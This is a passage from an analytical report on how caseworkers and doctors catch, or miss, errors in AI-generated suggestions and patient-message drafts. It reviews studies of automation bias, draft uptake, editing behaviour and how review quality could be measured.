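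Inattention is a third possible cause, but it is unlikely to have been the main one. Halfway through the test, one question told participants to pick an answer they would not otherwise have chosen, and only 63% did so. If inattention explained the results, the people who passed this check should have done much better than the rest. With the best chatbots they scored 77%, compared with 76% for everyone. On easy questions with a wrong suggestion they got 24% right, compared with 30% for everyone. A single check is a crude measure of attention, though, and someone can read instructions carefully without working through a benefit rule.

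The evidence best fits the explanation that caseworkers judge the suggestions poorly and have a mild tendency to underrate good chatbots. Greater trust would make them accept more wrong suggestions as well as more correct ones. If a chatbot were right on 85 of 100 questions, caseworkers would, at the rates in the whole test, override about 18 correct suggestions and miss about 12 of the 15 errors, so they would get about 70 questions right. If they trusted it completely, they would get 85 right and miss all 15 errors.

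Gosciak and colleagues are therefore right that, with a chatbot this accurate, caseworkers' failure to use correct suggestions is the larger problem. But trusting it completely would be rubber-stamping, and caseworkers would have to recognise some of its errors to score more than 85. Of the remedies the researchers discuss, telling users how accurate the chatbot is would mainly encourage them to agree with it more. Quoting the relevant policy would let them check an answer, if they had time. General warnings might lead them to reject correct answers too.

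### What the test left out

The researchers ran simulations to choose their sample size. They assumed that caseworkers who encountered too many errors would start rejecting every suggestion, much as people in the Wharton studies turned away from an algorithm after seeing it err. The caseworkers did not react that sharply, even to chatbots that were wrong on up to 21 questions. But unlike the Wharton participants, they got no feedback, so they could lose confidence only over errors they noticed themselves.

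The researchers also asked caseworkers not to look anything up. At work, 63% of them use Google at least once a day, and many consult policy manuals or colleagues. With those sources, they would probably have answered more questions correctly without the chatbot, and they might also have caught more of its wrong suggestions. Because the test measures what caseworkers can detect from memory, it is a fair guide to how well they would catch errors in a hurried review, but not in a thorough one.

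Some features of the design probably made errors harder to catch than in ordinary use. Experts had chosen the most plausible wrong answers, and participants said that only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. But the multiple-choice format may have made errors easier to catch, because the correct answer was always on the screen. A caseworker reading a chatbot's free-text reply has to think of the alternative without help.

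The caseworkers also did not use a live chatbot, where they would have had to phrase the question themselves and might have left out the fact on which the answer depends. The chatbot that inspired the experiment answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% when the researchers rewrote them as open questions.

### The developer's own pilot

That chatbot belongs to Nava, which builds technology for government agencies. According to Nava's *Introducing our pilot with Imagine LA* (2025), it answers from a curated set of sources and quotes them, which the suggestions in the experiment did not do.

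*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of them used the chatbot. They entered an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week, and use declined over time. The evidence that it made the work less burdensome was inconclusive, although the summary in Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* states that the tool reduced the burden of learning the rules. The outcomes that Chen and colleagues list do not include the share of wrong answers that caseworkers caught.

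Nava stands to gain from a good result. The Gates Foundation (2024) committed about $3.6 million to the company to pilot AI tools for caseworkers. Chen works at Nava, and the experiment's five authors all helped write the company's evaluation. The paper shows little sign of bias toward Nava, since it prominently reports that wrong suggestions misled caseworkers.

The company's headline claim, made by Chen and colleagues, is that the chatbot is estimated to improve caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%. This is a relative figure, equivalent to a rise from 49% to about 70%. The experiment did not test Nava's chatbot itself, and 51 of the 94 caseworkers who saw suggestions were shown a set that was at least 96% accurate. Based on a straight line fitted to the results, a chatbot that is right 85% of the time would produce a relative gain of about 42%, so the claim is reasonable for multiple-choice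 questions. Nava's chatbot scored 76% on open questions, where the predicted gain is about 32%.

Caseworkers in the pilot could choose when to use the chatbot. Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) reports that some did not open it when they felt they already knew the answer, while others preferred official websites or feared its rules were out of date. If people mostly consult a chatbot about things they find hard, even a mediocre one is likely to help. An office that puts a machine's draft in every file removes that choice, so its reviewers also see drafts for cases they could have handled alone. In the experiment, wrong suggestions harmed caseworkers' performance most on questions like those.

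## Doctors editing AI-drafted replies to patients

A doctor who checks an AI-drafted reply to a patient's message has to find errors and omissions in a paragraph of fluent prose, whereas the Los Angeles caseworkers chose from a list of answers. Patients send these messages through their clinic's secure website (the patient portal). More than 100 health systems already use generative AI to help answer them, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

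### Four faulty drafts among eighteen

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 primary care doctors 18 invented patient messages, each with a drafted reply to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained planted errors:

- One misspelt the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
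- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's illness as a stomach bug when the symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

Medical Economics reports that only five of the 20 doctors flagged the ketoacidosis and at least 13 missed each of the other errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, which implies about 13 misses for each of the other three. One doctor corrected all four.

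A doctor who approved every draft unchanged would have sent four faulty replies, and the average doctor sent about 2.7. So the doctors did some checking, but their catch rate ($q$) was only about one in three. The study mainly measured whether they dealt with the errors, so the results don't show how often they made any of the 14 sound drafts worse.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without any edits. Across all four drafts, the doctors missed about 53 of a possible 80 errors. Between 28 and 36 of those were in drafts they hadn't edited, and the other 17 to 25 were in drafts they had. The doctors edited more than half of the faulty drafts but fixed the error in only about a third, so a log of edits would make their review look more attentive than it was.

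In a survey afterwards, 95% of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% trustworthy and 70% accurate, and 80% said they reduced mental workload. Fifteen doctors, three-quarters of the group, thought the drafts were safe to use, although at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a reply containing an error.

Biro and colleagues suggest that doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. They did not vary the share of faulty drafts, so the experiment can't test this explanation. If they are right, doctors would miss a larger share of errors in a clinic where far fewer than four in 18 drafts are wrong.

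### What the missing comparison group would have shown

Every doctor in the experiment saw drafts, so the results show that doctors missed errors but not whether the drafts were the cause. The experiment did not measure $b$, the share of doctors who would have answered the same messages correctly without a draft.

This share probably differs between the four messages. A doctor who has not kept up with vaccination guidance would give outdated advice with or without a draft. But a doctor who reads a worried parent's message without a suggested diagnosis might well think of ketoacidosis, and in that case a draft that says "stomach bug" could cause the mistake. A second group of 20 doctors, writing unaided, would have helped, but only to detect large effects. On the ketoacidosis message, the comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference if about 68% of the unaided doctors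 got it right, compared with the 25% who did so with a draft.

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing a model's draft, or telling the model what to change. The drafts were generally accurate, but the researchers saw some automation bias when they were not. Much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice. Giving the model instructions took less effort than editing by hand but introduced new errors into the drafts. Nine doctors are too few to show how often any of this happens.

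### Oncologists who had already answered by hand

*The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment, run in 2023, that compared what the same doctors wrote with and without a draft. The researchers used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to write 100 scenarios in which a cancer patient asks about a symptom. Six radiation oncologists each answered 26 of them without a draft, then edited GPT-4's replies until they were fit to send.

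| | Written by hand | GPT-4's draft | Draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 34 words | 169 words | 160 words |
| Agreement between doctors (kappa) | 0.10 | – | 0.52 |

The edited replies resembled the drafts in content as well as length. Two other doctors sorted the content of the replies into ten categories, such as education, self-care and instructions to come in. The edited replies did not differ significantly from the drafts ($p = 0.81$), but they did differ significantly from replies written by hand ($p < 0.0001$). The doctors who edited the drafts had evidently kept most of their content, although a non-significant result does not prove that the drafts and edited replies were the same.

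Some of what the oncologists kept from the drafts was useful. Compared with the oncologists' own replies, the drafts contained more education, more self-care advice and more about what to do if things got worse. They were also less likely to tell the patient to come in, urgently or otherwise. The oncologists judged that 7.1% of the drafts could lead to severe harm if nobody edited them, and that one draft in 156 ratings could lead to death, mostly because the drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was. These ratings describe the unedited drafts, so they don't show how many of the dangerous passages the oncologists removed.

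Chen and colleagues suspect anchoring and automation bias. They take the rise in agreement as a sign that doctors were adopting the model's assessment instead of using the model to phrase their own. Kappa, the measure of agreement, is 0 when two people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Greater consistency would be welcome if the drafts were right, but two doctors who edit a wrong draft are likely to share its mistake, so a second doctor's review adds little protection.

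Trust in AI cannot be the whole explanation, because the oncologists did not know who had written the drafts. They thought a person had written 31% of GPT-4's replies, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study.

The oncologists had also answered the same messages themselves beforehand, yet their edited replies still resembled the AI's drafts. The veterinary radiologists who recorded a diagnosis first hardly changed it after seeing the AI's, but they were revising their own answer, while the oncologists were editing a draft they hadn't written. An office that asks reviewers to decide first may therefore need to show them that decision again while they edit.

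### What clinicians do when they have a choice

In both of these experiments, the doctors had to work from the draft. Hospital systems usually let clinicians choose whether to use it, and two studies of routine care recorded what they chose.

In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025), Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues followed 100 clinicians at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, for 16 weeks in 2024. Each clinician saw the patient's message and a GPT-4 draft, then clicked to start from the draft or from a blank reply. The system did not let anyone send a draft straight away. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), Soumik Mandal and colleagues at New York University analysed about ten months of activity logs from 75 health professionals. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered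 messaging in healthcare settings* adds the median times.

| | Groningen | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 919 replies | more than 55,000 received |
| Clinician started from the draft | 58% | 19.4% |
| Median time, blank reply | 157 seconds | 355 seconds |
| Median time, drafted reply | 153 seconds | 331 seconds |

The figure is higher in Groningen partly because only clinicians who had completed an online course got access to the drafts. It also overstates how much these clinicians used the drafts. By the researchers' main measure, only 227 of the 529 replies that began with a draft kept at least a tenth of its text, and those 227 made up a quarter of all replies. The researchers suspect that some clinicians had opened the draft by accident. But on a second measure, the replies that supposedly kept almost nothing had a median word overlap of 58% with the draft, compared with 16% for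 replies begun from a blank page. The real rate of use is probably between a quarter of all replies and the 58% that began with a draft.

When clinicians did keep a draft, they kept a lot of it. The median overlap in those 227 replies was 86%.

Drafts saved little time in either place. The Groningen time in the table covers only replies that kept a substantial part of the draft, and the 4-second difference could easily be chance. For those replies, clinicians spent 14 seconds less on writing but took 19 seconds longer to begin, presumably because they had to read the draft as well as the message. (Medians for separate steps do not add up to the median for the whole.) The New York clinicians saved 24 seconds when they used a draft. If they used one draft in five, spending about six seconds on each rejected draft would cancel that saving. The system also wrote drafts for messages that needed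 no answer, and 80% of all messages got no answer.

Even the 24 seconds may not be the drafts' doing. Clinicians chose when to use one, and they may have chosen the easy messages.

Other hospitals had similar experiences. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies and reports low use in live pilots, edits to nearly every draft and inconsistent time savings, but clinicians often felt less burdened. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found no significant change in reading or reply time at Stanford, though clinicians reported a lower task load and less exhaustion.

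One sample draft from a San Diego pilot, shown in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, ends with a notice that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" a named person. The notice was in the draft before anyone had reviewed it, so the notice alone doesn't prove that a review took place. In this case, the doctor did replace the 103-word draft with 59 words.

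### The Dartmouth comparison of drafts and replies

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (July 2026) announced an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinicians, and suggested that doctors may lose time editing AI drafts. The underlying study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), did not measure time, and no clinician edited a draft. The hospital does not allow the models to answer live messages.

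The researchers instead compared models' drafts with replies that clinicians had written independently. They used about 144,000 of the conversations to train models and drew their test messages from the remaining 2,000. A separate language model, which agreed with expert annotators 96% of the time, matched each draft with the clinician's reply sentence by sentence. It counted what a clinician would have to delete from the draft and add to it to arrive at their own reply.

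The researchers tested the leading commercial models only on 100 partly synthetic messages. About 20% of the draft from the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the clinician's reply, and the draft covered about 43% of what the clinician had written. The researchers combined the two figures into a single score and concluded that the best drafts would reduce editing by 25% to 26%.

Another clinician's reply scored 24% as a draft, so that result is better than it sounds. Clinicians answer the same message so differently that a mismatch is weak evidence that a draft is wrong. Some differences do matter medically. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in only 2% of drafts. Those models gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies, so they tended to explain what was wrong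 where a clinician might first have asked another question.

The score also assumes that clinicians will edit a draft until it matches the reply they would have written alone, but the oncologists in Boston cut an average of nine words from drafts five times as long as their own replies. If a study measured, for the same messages, both the edits needed to reach the clinician's own reply and the edits the clinician made, the difference would show how much of the draft had replaced the clinician's own answer, but not whether the patient was worse off.

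### Choosing a draft, then editing it

In practice, clinicians first decide whether to start from a draft, and then edit it if they do. Their reluctance to use drafts shows mostly in that first decision. Biro and colleagues tested only the editing, and their participants left most of the errors in. Staff who ignore 80% of drafts can therefore still be careless when editing the other 20%.

Data from the departments in Groningen suggest that starting from a draft and keeping its text are separate habits. Ear, nose and throat specialists started from the draft for 93% of replies and kept a substantial part of it in 43% of those. Oncologists started from it for only 21%, but kept a substantial part in 53% of those. Across the nine larger departments, there was no clear link between how often clinicians started from a draft and how often they kept its text.

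Let $u$ be the share of wrong drafts that clinicians start from, and $c$ the chance that they correct the error in a draft they have chosen. If $b$ is their chance of getting the case right from a blank reply, the catch rate for all wrong drafts is

$$q = u\,c + (1-u)\,b.$$

Suppose that $c$ is one-third, as in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, and that $b$ is 80%, an invented figure. If clinicians start from a fifth of the wrong drafts, $q$ is 71%. It falls to 53% if they start from 58% of them, and to 33% if they start from all of them, although they edit equally badly in all three cases. A hospital that measured $q$ in the first year, when clinicians were hesitant to use the tool, would be reassured. It would then see $q$ fall as they used the tool more, even if they were as careful as before.

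The first stage could also work as a filter, if clinicians reject the drafts that are wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) offers some evidence that they do. It used an automated checker to look for errors in 1,570 drafts, of which clinicians had used 132. The checker found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one. The used drafts contained 36 errors in total, whereas 132 drafts picked at random would have contained about 86.

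Doctors seem to be best at filtering out conspicuous faults. The drafts they used were less likely than unused drafts to leave the patient's question unanswered, contain another patient's data or greet the patient by the wrong name. Some subtler clinical errors were slightly more common in the used drafts. For example, the share that failed to say the patient needed more urgent care was 1.1 percentage points higher. That is one or two drafts in a group of 132, so chance could explain it. It is still unsafe to assume that doctors filter out such errors, because most doctors in Biro's study missed errors of this kind.

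Clinicians also choose drafts for reasons other than accuracy. In New York they preferred short, readable and informative ones, and support staff liked a warmer tone than physicians did. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians compared replies to 51 messages and rated those from two newer systems above the drafts from the hospital's record software. The newer replies were better mainly in completeness and empathy, and less so in correctness. If that holds more widely, clinicians will start from more drafts mainly because the drafts read better. Patients could still gain overall if wrong drafts become rare enough, but each wrong draft would be more likely to reach the second stage.

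### Evidence that editing can work

Research on drafted clinical notes gives a more favourable picture of the second stage. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes that software had drafted by listening to 200 appointments. Clinicians mostly changed clinical facts, such as orders for tests (40.0%) and symptoms (30.3%), and seldom changed the style (7.2%). This counts against the conjecture, drawn earlier from the Wharton experiments, that a few cosmetic changes might satisfy people. The study does not show how many errors clinicians left uncorrected.

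*For the record*, a review of such software, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The doctors did far worse with drafted replies. Someone who was at the appointment can compare the note with what they remember, whereas a doctor answering a portal message has to work out what the reply should say. The review adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot even in notes.

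### The data that would join the two stages

Researchers can measure both stages together only if they know, for each message, whether the draft was wrong, whether the clinician started from it, and whether the error remained in the reply the patient received. Each of the closest studies lacks one of these. Biro and colleagues knew which drafts were wrong and what the doctors sent, but gave the doctors no choice about using a draft. The Groningen researchers knew whether clinicians started from the draft and what they sent, but did not assess whether the drafts were correct. They describe the results as pointing to safe use, but word counts and timings cannot establish that. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails* links errors to the clinicians' choices, but its comparison covers only the drafts, not the replies patients received.

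Therefore, none of these studies measures $u$ and $c$ on the same messages. The service studies also don't provide $b$. To measure it, a hospital would have to withhold the draft from a random share of messages and have independent clinicians judge all the replies without knowing which ones began as drafts.

If 7% of drafts were dangerous, as the Boston oncologists judged, and clinicians started from a fifth of all drafts, dangerous or not, a hospital would need about 7,000 drafts to find 100 dangerous ones that clinicians had used. The New York logs are already large enough, with more than 55,000 messages. The main expense is paying clinicians to judge the drafts. A hospital that only wanted to know $c$ could have them check only the roughly 1,400 drafts its staff had used and the replies they sent.

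Planting errors in the drafts would take less work, but in live use any error the doctor missed would go to a real patient. A hospital could do it only if someone else checked every reply to a draft with a planted error before it was sent, and even that delay might be too long for a message about a possible blood clot.
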